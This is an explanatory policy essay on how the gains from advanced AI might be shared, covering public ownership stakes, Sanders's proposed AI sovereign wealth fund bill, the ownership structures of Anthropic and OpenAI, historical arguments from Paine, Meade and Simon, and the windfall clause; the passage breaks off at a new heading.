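# Sharing the benefits of advanced AI: public ownership, dividends and AI as a public good

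## What there is to share, and the ways it reaches people

In AI policy, benefit sharing means spreading the gains from artificial intelligence beyond the people and firms that own it. Proposals range from government ownership of AI companies to relying on ordinary competition. Most respond to the worry that if AI systems take over much of the work people are now paid to do, the income from that work could move from many millions of wage earners to a much smaller number of shareholders.

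Nobody knows yet how large the gains from AI will be. In *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, the Congressional Research Service reports that some people in the industry foresee material abundance, while critics think such hopes are overblown. As of July 2026, the Service found no evidence of widespread disruption to jobs. Spending is already large. Big US technology companies put about $420 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, and projections for 2026 exceed $1 trillion worldwide.

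### Five channels and a $100 job

Gains from a new technology reach people through five main channels.

- **Wages.** Workers with a better tool may produce more and earn more, and new jobs appear. The channel can also run backwards, when the tool replaces the worker.
- **Lower prices.** Buyers pay less for the same thing. Economists use the term consumer surplus for the value a buyer gets beyond the price paid. It never shows up on a payslip, so people tend to overlook it.
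- **Ownership.** An equity stake is a share in the ownership of a company, with or without votes. Its holder gains when the company pays out part of its profit, as a dividend, or when the stake itself rises in price.
- **Taxes.** Governments take part of wages, profits and sales, and can hand the money out again. Universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, is the best-known version.
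- **Public services.** A clinic or school that uses AI to do more on the same budget passes the gain on in kind, to people who may own no shares at all.

In a hypothetical case, a shop pays a bookkeeper $100 a month to do its accounts. A new AI service can do them equally well with $10 of computing.

Suppose many firms sell such a service. Any firm that charges $50 loses its customers to one that charges $40, and the price falls towards $10. The shop saves $90. Now suppose a single firm sells it. That firm only has to undercut the bookkeeper, so it charges $99. The shop saves $1 and the firm keeps $89.

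| Monthly gain or loss | Competition (price $10) | Monopoly (price $99) |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | +$90 | +$1 |
| AI company | $0 | +$89 |
| Bookkeeper, before finding other work | −$100 | −$100 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 |

The total is negative because the shop has the same accounts as before, the AI company has used $10 of computing, and the bookkeeper's hours now produce nothing. This counts free time as worth nothing, which undervalues it somewhat. Society gets richer only when the bookkeeper does other valuable work. With a new job at $70, the bookkeeper's loss shrinks to $30 and the total becomes a gain of $60. So competition determines who gets the $90 saving, but the total gain depends on what work the bookkeeper can find.

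The 21% US federal tax on company profits would take about $19 of the monopolist's $89, and a public fund that held half the company's shares would have a claim on half of the remaining $70. In the competitive column both would collect roughly nothing, because the money has already gone to the shop and there is no profit to collect from. Profit taxes and public shareholdings therefore bring in the most where prices have not fallen. Someone who expects fierce competition among AI companies should expect little money from either, and should also see less need for them.

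The table's $10 covers only the cost of running the service, not of training the model. If training costs $20 per job, a price of $10 would bankrupt every supplier, and even a competitive price would have to be about $30. Of the monopolist's $89, $20 then repays the investment and the other $69 is economic rent, meaning income above what was needed to bring about the investment or work that earned it. In principle, a government could take the whole $69 and still get the AI. If it took the $20 as well, nobody would have a reason to train the next model. In practice, it is very hard to tell how much of the income is rent, because investors back many ventures, most of them fail, and the returns from the successes have to cover the losses.

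Second, the $10 of computing is also somebody's income. If chips or data centres are scarce, their owners can collect rents too, no matter how hard AI services compete with one another. The sums are large. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported from its prospectus in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*.

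### Terms for the argument

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets. When the monopolist displaces the bookkeeper, almost the whole $99 moves from the labour share to the capital share. Under competition the effect is less clear, because the shop has $90 left over and may spend it on things that people make.

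Redistribution moves income after someone has earned it. For example, the government might tax the $89 and send the bookkeeper a cheque. Predistribution spreads ownership or access beforehand. The bookkeeper might hold shares in the AI company before the service launches, or the shop might get the service at cost from a public provider. The two approaches can leave people equally well off, but they differ in who has to act and when, and in how easily a later government can undo them.

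"Public good" has a narrower meaning in economics than in speeches. Economists use it for something that one person can use without leaving less for others (non-rival) and that people cannot easily be stopped from using (non-excludable). Street lighting is the usual example. The bookkeeping service requires a password, so it is excludable. A model with open weights comes closer to being a public good, because its developer has published its numerical parameters so that anyone can run it.

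A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund owned by a state. Many grew out of oil or mineral income, but *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) traces the idea to mid-19th-century Texas, which used the proceeds of land sales to pay for schools. Such a fund can keep its returns, spend them on services or pay a citizen dividend, an equal cash payment to every resident or citizen. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth.

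### Income is one question and control another

Company law lets AI companies almost completely separate who receives their income from who controls their systems, and Anthropic is a very clear example. Debate about public stakes in these companies often conflates the two.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes several classes of stock. One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders organised, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to income. Another class, also without income, lets a body of financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the board. A third class, held mainly by business partners, has full economic rights but no vote. Ordinary investors get one vote per share, but together they cannot outvote the founders' share on general shareholder matters.

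Claims on Anthropic's profits are divided differently from votes. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon held 14.6% of the company after the share sale and Google held 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. The founders hold 12.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Amazon therefore has a larger claim on future profits than the founders do, but cannot vote for the company's directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trustees.

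A government could take a share of a company's income, a say in its decisions, or both. Non-voting shares would give it only income, while a "golden share" could give it special powers over the company's decisions without any income. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would require both income and votes. A dividend does not address the fear that a few people will steer a very powerful technology, but people who mainly fear poverty may not care who sits on the board.

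The separation between ownership and control is not complete, because a shareholder that a company depends on for business has little need for votes. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but they rent it chips, resell its models and sell rival models of their own. Sales through cloud marketplaces, mostly theirs and Microsoft's, made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

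### Who owns the leading companies now

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The shares closed that day at $97.17, which ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) says valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives $1.3 trillion for the same day. The two figures appear to count shares differently. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the company, which implies a total of about 13.3 billion shares, worth $1.3 trillion at the closing price. The $1.75 trillion figure implies about 18 billion shares, presumably because it includes employee awards and notes that can still turn into shares.

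Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares offered in its IPO for small investors, Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. That is at most 196 million shares, or only about 1.5% of the company.

OpenAI is still private. In October 2025 it turned its operating business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts the Foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, and only the Foundation appoints the board. These percentages are probably out of date, because Microsoft's figure dates from the October 2025 restructuring (金融界, *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元*, 2026) and OpenAI has issued many shares since.

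When a company issues new shares, existing owners' percentages fall. This is called dilution, and it matters for every plan to give the public a stake. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in February, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. That investment bought 110/840, or about 13%, of the enlarged company. Everyone else's percentage shrinks by the same proportion, so a holder with 27% who bought nothing would drop to about 23.5%. The holder is no poorer that day, because the company now has $110 billion more in cash. But a public fund's 5% stake would shrink with each funding round if the fund never bought more shares. SoftBank, which kept buying, held about 13% by November after investing $64.6 billion in total, according to 新浪网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), which cited SoftBank's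 results.

OpenAI reportedly raised another $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It has delayed its initial public offering to the first half of 2027. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company wanted a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September but lowered its target when investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

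Google, the third of the leading developers and the maker of the Gemini models, is part of Alphabet, which has had public shareholders for two decades. Anyone with a broad US index fund already owns a small share of it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Alphabet and seven other large technology companies with significant AI business make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies.

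These valuations are what investors will pay for a claim on future profits, not cash available to share, and the specialist AI companies' present profits are thin. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Mowshowitz still regards the company as profitable, citing $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Either way, there is not much to pay out yet. Even the full market values look modest when divided among enough people. ABC News calculates that $1 trillion split among everyone on Earth would give each person a single payment of almost $122.

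Ownership by a body with a public purpose does not by itself move money to the public either. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation's holdings stood at about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and its grants that year came to about $41 million, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held, though the restructuring was only two months old and shares in a private company are hard to sell.

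### The debate from 2020 to 2026

- **2020.** Researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI firm, made in advance, to give away part of any extremely large profits.
- **2021.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in an essay that the United States tax large companies and land and pay the proceeds to every adult citizen.
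- **2025.** President Donald Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to draft plans for a US sovereign wealth fund. His government also began to take stakes in companies, Intel among them, as Zuckerman recounts.
- **Spring 2026.** OpenAI put out a set of policy ideas. By 9 June, when it updated the page for *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), it had received more than 400 responses.
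- **June 2026.** Trump spoke of AI companies "giving back something to the public". On 18 June Sanders introduced his bill for a 50% public stake. Altman had met him earlier that month and, by the account of Munis (2026), in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*, agreed that the public should have equity but would not support half. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) drew the contrast between the two politicians: Trump was discussing voluntary stakes, Sanders a compulsory one.
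- **July 2026.** Altman was reportedly floating the idea that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a US fund, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, a stake. Days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks.
- **August 2026.** The Congressional Research Service noted that the White House had released no details of its plans as of July. It also listed a £500 million fund that Britain had launched during the year to invest in domestic AI start-ups.
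- **November and December 2026.** Anthropic went public, and OpenAI put its own offering off to 2027.

Five positions have come out of this, and they differ in what they would do about the $89 that the monopolist kept. Supporters of public ownership want the state to hold a large block of voting shares, so that it receives much of the $89 and helps decide how the company behaves. A second group wants companies to agree to hand over a smaller stake or part of any extreme profits. A third would leave ownership alone, tax the $89 and pay people cash. A fourth advocates public AI, meaning models, computing power or services that are publicly funded or governed and open to all on fair terms, so that the shop never has to pay $99. The fifth relies on rival companies to bring the price down and on existing taxes to collect from the profit that remains. It also distrusts the state as a shareholder.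 American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that government stakes could reduce innovation and protect the incumbents whose profits are at issue.

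## The case for public ownership of large voting stakes

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wants the American public to own half of every large AI company, with voting rights, without paying for it. That is ten times the stake Altman was reportedly floating. Sanders made the case in the Senate on 1 June 2026, as Thomson Reuters reported, and at more length in a New York Times op-ed.

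*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, by Sanders, argues that everyone should share in the wealth from AI because the models were built on everyone's knowledge. AI companies trained them on books, songs, journalism, computer code, research and ordinary conversation accumulated over generations, mostly without asking, crediting or paying anyone. Sanders compares this knowledge to an oil field but considers it far more valuable.

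The op-ed also argues that a few executives are making decisions that could put huge numbers of people out of work, and that the public has no vote on them. With half the shares, the government could block such decisions. This argument for public control would hold even if the companies had paid for every page they trained on. Sanders told reporters that he wants to go further than Altman by giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

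Sanders calls the training material both stolen and a common inheritance, but these two claims support different remedies. If a company stole a novelist's book, it owes that novelist, and sending the same cheque to every American does not settle the debt. An equal dividend makes sense only if the book belongs to a common inheritance in which everyone has an equal share, and in that case the novelist has no special grievance. The inheritance claim is also much older than the theft claim.

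### Paine, Meade and Simon

Thomas Paine applied the idea to land in *Agrarian Justice*, a pamphlet he wrote in the winter of 1795–96. He argued that nobody made the earth, so in its natural state it belonged to everyone. Farmers rightly owned the improvements they made, but nobody could separate these from the soil, so landowners ended up with both. Paine concluded that every landowner owes the community a "ground-rent". He wanted a national fund to pay everyone, rich or poor, £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50, because he regarded the money as a right and not as charity. A levy on estates at death would finance the fund. He estimated the natural part of all property at a tenth and set the basic rate at that level, with a higher rate where there were no direct heirs.

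Paine is an awkward precedent for Sanders because he reserved equal shares for things nobody made. He wrote that property people invent could be divided equally only if everyone had contributed equally, "which can never be the case". Knowledge is clearly property of this kind. Later in the pamphlet, he adds that nobody grows rich without society's help and that the rich owe part of their fortune back. This is closer to Sanders's position, but it applies to fortunes made in any industry.

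Paine's claimants had also lost the use of land, since nobody else can farm a field once a landowner fences it. Training a model on an encyclopedia doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so the AI version of the argument needs some other injury. The best candidate is that the model then competes with the people whose work it was trained on, as when a profession's accounting manuals and worked examples help to train the service that replaces the bookkeeper. Where this happens, the grievance is real, but it more directly supports compensating the bookkeeper than paying everyone a dividend.

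The British economist James Meade, who won a Nobel prize in 1977, made a case for public ownership that did not depend on who had contributed what. In a 1964 book on property and equality, he worried that automation would hold wages down and send most income to the owners of machines. He proposed that the state own part of the nation's capital and pay out the return as an equal "social dividend". In *Agathotopia* (1989) he suggested a share of roughly half, under what he called "topsy-turvy nationalisation". Under ordinary nationalisation, the state managed an industry but much of the income went to compensate the old owners. Meade wanted the state to receive the income and leave management in private hands. Sanders also proposes a half share, but unlike Meade he wants it to give the public a say in how the companies are run.

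Herbert Simon, another Nobel-winning economist and one of the founders of AI research, came closest to the argument Sanders now makes. *A Basic Income for All* begins with the enormous gap between average incomes in rich and poor countries. Simon attributed the gap mainly to what a society has accumulated, above all its knowledge, including how to run organisations, rather than to laziness. From the size of the gap he guessed that this inheritance produces about 90% of income in a country like the United States, and he held that the whole society owns it jointly. On that view, a 90% income tax would only return the money to its owners. Simon considered a lower rate of 70%, which by his figures would pay for all existing government programmes and leave about $8,000 a year for every inhabitant. People would keep 30% of their income, three times the share he guessed came from their own efforts.

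### Whether contributing makes anyone an owner

Simon's comparison is good evidence that people owe most of their income to their surroundings, but it does not settle who should own what those surroundings produce. People often contribute to things without acquiring a share in them. A teacher has no claim on a former pupil's salary, and volunteers who write for Wikipedia choose to give their work away.

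The argument from contribution also doesn't establish a particular percentage. The Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory for dividing a joint gain, gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. Suppose the people who wrote the training material count as one party and the developer as another, and neither can produce anything alone. Each then gets half, which matches Sanders's figure. If the investors who paid for the chips count as a third indispensable party, the writers' share drops to a third. And if the writers bargained individually, almost any one of them could withdraw without making the model worse. The 50% figure depends on who counts as a party, and Sanders does not derive it.

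Simon's argument does not explain why AI should owe this debt more than other industries do, because it also applies to dentists and supermarkets. Drug companies rely on centuries of chemistry, yet nobody proposes to take half their shares on that ground. Sanders's supporters can answer that drug companies use what chemists found out, whereas language models use the texts themselves as raw material and can stand in for the people who wrote them. That distinction is fair and probably justifies asking more of model developers than of dentists.

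This argument cannot justify all of Sanders's bill, which also takes half of each company that makes AI chips or industrial robots. Nor does it show that the public should hold votes, since someone who accepts every step from Paine to Simon could still collect the debt with a tax instead of taking shares. The case for voting stakes therefore has to rest mainly on the argument about power.

### What the bill would do

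The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, as Sanders's bill is called, would impose an excise tax that companies pay in their own shares. A company becomes liable when its AI business takes in more than $200 million in a year. The test is sales, not profit, and it adds together companies under common control. Four kinds of business count:

- data centres that develop or run AI at scale, or that exceed 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware;
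- chips, computers, networking and storage equipment for AI;
- developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust every year;
- advanced robotics.

The company must issue new shares until the Treasury holds exactly half, and may not buy back old shares to hand over instead. American Action Forum's critical analysis, *An End to AI Competition*, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which must issue 100 more. Giving the government a fraction *f* of the enlarged company takes *f*/(1 − *f*) new shares for each existing one. At 50% that is one for one, which halves every existing holder's percentage. Amazon's 14.6% of Anthropic would become 7.3%, and the OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI, if that figure still holds, would become 13%. The company would be no poorer, since it would keep the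 same cash and chips. A company that underpays would owe 60% instead, or 150 new shares for every 100 existing ones.

The Treasury would receive half of each class of shares, so founders could not use a special class to keep votes from it. Half is not a majority, so a few allied shareholders who held the other half could tie a vote against the government. If thousands of small investors held that half instead, many would not vote, and the government would win almost every ballot.

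#### Later share issues and staff pay

Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the press release for the bill, describes a "one-time" tax. For a company that keeps raising money, it is nothing of the kind. Whenever the company issues more shares, it must issue the same number to the public fund for free. This keeps the public's stake from shrinking through dilution, but it is expensive for the other owners. Take a company worth $100 billion, already half public, that raises $10 billion from a new investor:

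| Value of holding ($ billion) | Before | After, without the levy | After, with the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing private owners | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Public fund | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| New investor | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The investor will not pay $10 billion for less than $10 billion of stock, so the existing private owners bear the whole cost. The fund gains half of whatever the company raises. If the Act had applied to the $110 billion that OpenAI announced in February, it would have moved $55 billion from the other shareholders to the fund. The levy does not apply to loans, so companies with data centres to build would have a strong reason to borrow instead of selling stock, and heavy borrowing makes a company more likely to fail.

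The same rule covers shares that employees receive as pay, including shares promised before the law passed. An engineer might be due 1,000 shares worth $1,000 each. The first levy doubles the number of shares and cuts the value of each to about $500, so the promised $1 million becomes about $500,000. To make up the difference, the company would have to give the engineer 2,000 shares and the fund another 2,000. Supporters can answer that stock held by AI company staff is the sort of wealth the bill is meant to spread, and that these companies could pay in cash. Large companies could, but a younger one that has just passed $200 million in sales, with little cash and many unvested shares promised to staff, would struggle to do so.

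#### Breaking up mixed companies

Sanders conceded in the op-ed that a public stake is complicated when AI is only part of a company's business. The bill would split such companies. Within 90 days, an AI business would have to leave all other lines of business. It could not finance companies in those lines, share officers or directors with them or enter joint ventures with them, and none of them could hold it. Alphabet would have to separate Gemini, its AI chips and its AI data centres from YouTube and advertising. Read literally, the ban on outside holders would also force Amazon to part with its Anthropic shares, though courts could take "held" to mean "controlled".

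Ninety days is very short for this. Companies normally take a year or more to spin off one division voluntarily, and here the parts share staff, computing and customers. If a company misses the deadline, the tax is still due, even though the entity that owes it may not exist yet.

#### Who would vote the shares

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI inside the Treasury, rather than individual citizens, would hold the shares and have the power to sell and vote them. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. The commission would have a chair, a vice-chair, and one member each for labour, fund management, AI expertise, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four members could belong to the same party.

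The commission would use its votes to put as many representatives as it can on each company's board. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives could pursue those goals even when doing so hurt the company, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would publish its votes every quarter. The drafting is careless in places. The text bars commissioners from serving on AI company boards, but a few pages later it requires yearly reports on what commissioners do on those boards.

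The commission's only financial goal is solvency. If it voted to hold back a product that would put a million people out of work, it would be doing its job, but it would also reduce the value of the fund that pays for the dividend. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), a sympathetic critique from Schneier on Security, raises the same tension when it warns that public ownership ties the public interest to company profits and valuations.

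### A thousand dollars a year, and where it would come from

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations. An annual payout of five per cent would be $350 billion. Dividing all of it equally among roughly 342 million Americans would give each person about $1,020 a year, or $85 a month, and leave nothing for the health care, education and housing that the bill also mentions.

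If half of the covered companies is worth $7 trillion, together they must be worth $14 trillion. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI at a little over $850 billion on 9 June, when Anthropic was approaching $1 trillion, so half of the two comes to less than $1 trillion. The other $6 trillion has to come mostly from chipmakers, cloud computing and the AI divisions of the technology giants, so the fund would mainly own hardware and data centres, where the argument from common knowledge is weakest. The estimate also assumes that investors would value the companies as highly after the law as before. If prices fell by 30%, the yearly sum would drop to about $715 a person.

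Press accounts have made the payment sound more certain than it is. On the day Sanders introduced the bill, Fortune (2026) described yearly $1,000 cheques out of an expected 5% dividend from the AI companies. Sanders's own summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* probably encouraged this by promising that the fund "would pay out" 5% a year. In the Senate text, the 5% is only "authorized to be appropriated". This permits Congress to spend up to that amount, but Congress would have to pass another law each year, or a standing one, before anyone got a cheque. It could spend the money on housing instead, or spend none of it. The 5% is also a share of the fund's market value, not a dividend the companies have agreed to pay.

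Most of the money for the payouts does not exist yet. The fund could not sell shares to make them. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable, Roll Call reported. A company pays the same dividend on every share, so for the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, or 5% of their value. Large American companies have lately paid a little over 1%. At 1.2%, the fund would collect $84 billion, about $245 a person, and the specialist AI developers would contribute almost nothing.

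None of the ways to close the gap is attractive. The commission could press companies to pay dividends out of money they need for research and computing. Congress could top up the payments from ordinary taxes, but then they would no longer be a share of AI's gains. Or the fund could sell some shares, which the text does not clearly forbid as long as no payout requires it. Selling 5% of its holding each year would reduce the fund's stake in each company from half to a quarter in about 14 years, and its voting power would fall as well.

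The better defence of the plan is its potential long-term return. A profits tax collects little from companies that make no profit, but shares give the public a claim on whatever those companies earn in 2040. If AI companies become enormously profitable, the public would already own half of them without having paid for the shares. On that view, the $1,000 is not the main reason for the plan, and Sanders should not have led with it.

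### Other objections to the design

Under the bill's $200 million threshold, a company with $199 million in AI sales owes nothing, but one with a few million dollars more must give the public half ownership. If the company is worth $2 billion at that point, crossing the threshold costs its owners $1 billion, and the company would have to double in value for them to recover the loss. Some owners would turn customers away to stay below the threshold, and others would sell for cash to a giant that had already paid the tax, which would make the industry more concentrated. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the bill a war on building start-ups, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The tax would matter to start-ups even though, as supporters can fairly say, no true start-up has $200 million in sales, because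 nearly every founder hopes to get there and investors price a young company by what it might become. The bill could easily remove most of the problem by using a levy that rises gradually from zero.

Critics quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move abroad. Under the bill, a company that left would still be treated as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of the new company, or if its managers still ran it mainly from the United States and it kept a significant part of its business there. That should stop most existing companies from leaving, but it does much less to stop a founder from setting up in London or Singapore from the start.

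The American Action Forum objects that one shareholder would have representatives on the boards of all the competing AI companies, which antitrust law generally forbids for private investors. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating rivals' conduct, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has orders to pursue the same five goals. That doubt seems justified, because the representatives could all push for slower automation without coordinating.

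The fund would also hold only shares in AI companies. Sovereign wealth funds usually invest surplus government revenue, as Schena (2026) notes, and Norway's, which Sanders holds up as a model, used its oil money to buy shares in thousands of companies. In response to worries about a crash, Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses, not the government. That is true in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, but households that had come to rely on the payment would still lose income. Those households also vote, which is part of why Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, expects the government to make sure the companies never fail. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for one with other money.

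Opponents would certainly sue. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied that rule to a programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, so courts could strike down a levy in kind even if Congress ordered it. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on a few dozen companies. Sanders presumably calls his levy an excise on AI activity to avoid this requirement. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court upheld a one-time tax tied to undistributed foreign profits but expressly left open whether Congress may tax people's holdings.

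Supporters would answer that every tax takes property without compensation, and that it should not matter whether a company pays in dollars or in stock. That would be persuasive if the government only wanted money, but it also wants seats on the board, and no ordinary tax gives the collector a vote on how the taxpayer runs its business. This control over the company is the bill's best political justification, but it is probably also its greatest legal risk.

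### The 69% poll and the state of the bill

A poll reported in July 2026 appeared to show that a large majority of Americans supported public ownership of big AI firms. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, described this as a fringe idea that had become a majority position. The polling company Verasight had questioned 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June, just as Sanders introduced the bill. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) names no outside sponsor.

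Half the respondents read that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and 69% of these 849 people were in favour. The other 841 read the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64% were in favour. With groups of this size, the five-point gap could be chance. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026) breaks the answers down by party. When the question didn't name Sanders, 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the transfer. Republican support was 48% when it did.

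Support is high for so drastic a measure, but it is weaker than these numbers suggest. The question had no "not sure" option, so respondents had to pick a side. Where the same survey did offer that option, between a third and a little over half of people chose it. Only 21% of those who read the version without a name were strongly in favour. The question also didn't mention that a government commission would vote the shares, or that existing shareholders, including pension savers, would lose half their holding. It is reasonable to conclude that the public likes the idea of a large share in AI companies, but nobody has asked whether it likes this bill.

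The bill's findings also quote OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as evidence of industry support. None of the quotations endorses a compulsory transfer of half the shares, and Musk's is about federal cheques and does not mention a fund.

The Senate referred the bill, S. 4825, to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. In mid-August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed one sponsor and no further action, and there has been no news of a hearing or vote since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

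## The case for stakes and profits that companies agree to give up

People who favour agreed transfers expect them to deliver something sooner, and with less damage, than a compulsory levy like Sanders's. A company that hands over shares willingly has no reason to sue or to set up in Singapore, and its investors can read the terms before they put money in. But companies will mostly agree to what they can easily afford, and somebody has to enforce the agreements years later, when honouring them may cost far more.

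### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out the most detailed agreement of this kind in *The Windfall Clause*. A firm would sign a contract now, while nobody knows which company, if any, will make enormous profits from AI. If the firm later made such profits, it would owe a share of them, which would rise as profits grew, to an outside body that would spend the money to benefit people everywhere. *The Windfall Clause* suggests a rough trigger of annual pre-tax profits of at least 1% of the world's economic output.

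The idea is plausible because companies sign early. A company gives up little by promising to share a fortune it is unlikely to make, and people bargain more calmly before some of them are much richer than the rest. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the money to insure people whose skills AI makes unsaleable, to limit the political power of a few shareholders, and to cross borders, which taxes rarely do. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle-ground approach, for cases where taxes might not be enough. A company that chooses to sign is then obliged to pay.

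The report offers a schedule purely as an illustration. It works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the slice of profit inside its bracket. Take a firm whose profit is 2% of world output, and put world output at $120 trillion, a round number close to today's. The firm earns $2.4 trillion and owes the following:

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the slice | Owed |
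|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | $0 |
| Total | | $2,400 billion | $250.8 billion |

That is 0.209% of world output and a little over 10% of the firm's profit. Divided equally, it would come to about $30 a year for each person on Earth. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so the amount owed never jumps as it does at $200 million of sales under Sanders's bill.

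When the report came out, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. Alphabet, which made about $132 billion after tax in 2025, would now owe less than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing.

### Whether directors may sign it

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, allows a company to promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars, even though its directors have to act in the company's interest. Delaware courts rarely second-guess business decisions, but they expect charitable gifts to be reasonable in size. As a rough guide, they use the federal limit on tax deductions, 10% of a company's taxable income, which the payment in the table would slightly exceed.

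The report argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors signed. It compares the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, shortly after investors valued the company at $100 million. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax, but that doesn't make the grant excessive.

To show how small the expected cost could be, the report imagines a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. It would then owe $488 billion a year. Discounting future money at 10% a year gives

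0.01 × $488 billion × (0.9<sup>41</sup> ÷ 0.1) ≈ $649 million,

which is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year.

This calculation is out of date. With the windfall moved up to 2036 and its chance raised to 10%, the same formula gives about $170 billion. Those inputs are also invented, but investors who value Anthropic at $1.3 trillion are clearly counting on very large profits well before 2060. So the legal argument gets weaker just as the clause becomes relevant. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that firms would be less willing to sign once they could see a windfall ahead. But OpenAI and Anthropic are now both public benefit corporations, and Delaware law lets their directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns, so they probably have more room to sign than an ordinary company would.

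The report also covers ways a signatory could cheat. It could book profits in a subsidiary, so the contract should count the profits of the whole corporate group. It could rush the money out as dividends, but the law doesn't let a company pay shareholders out of money it owes to someone else. It could sell its AI to a firm that never signed, but then the sale price would count as profit. These answers are reasonable, but they all assume that a court can still enforce a judgment against a company earning 2% of world output, which is much less certain.

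### A model of when rivals would join

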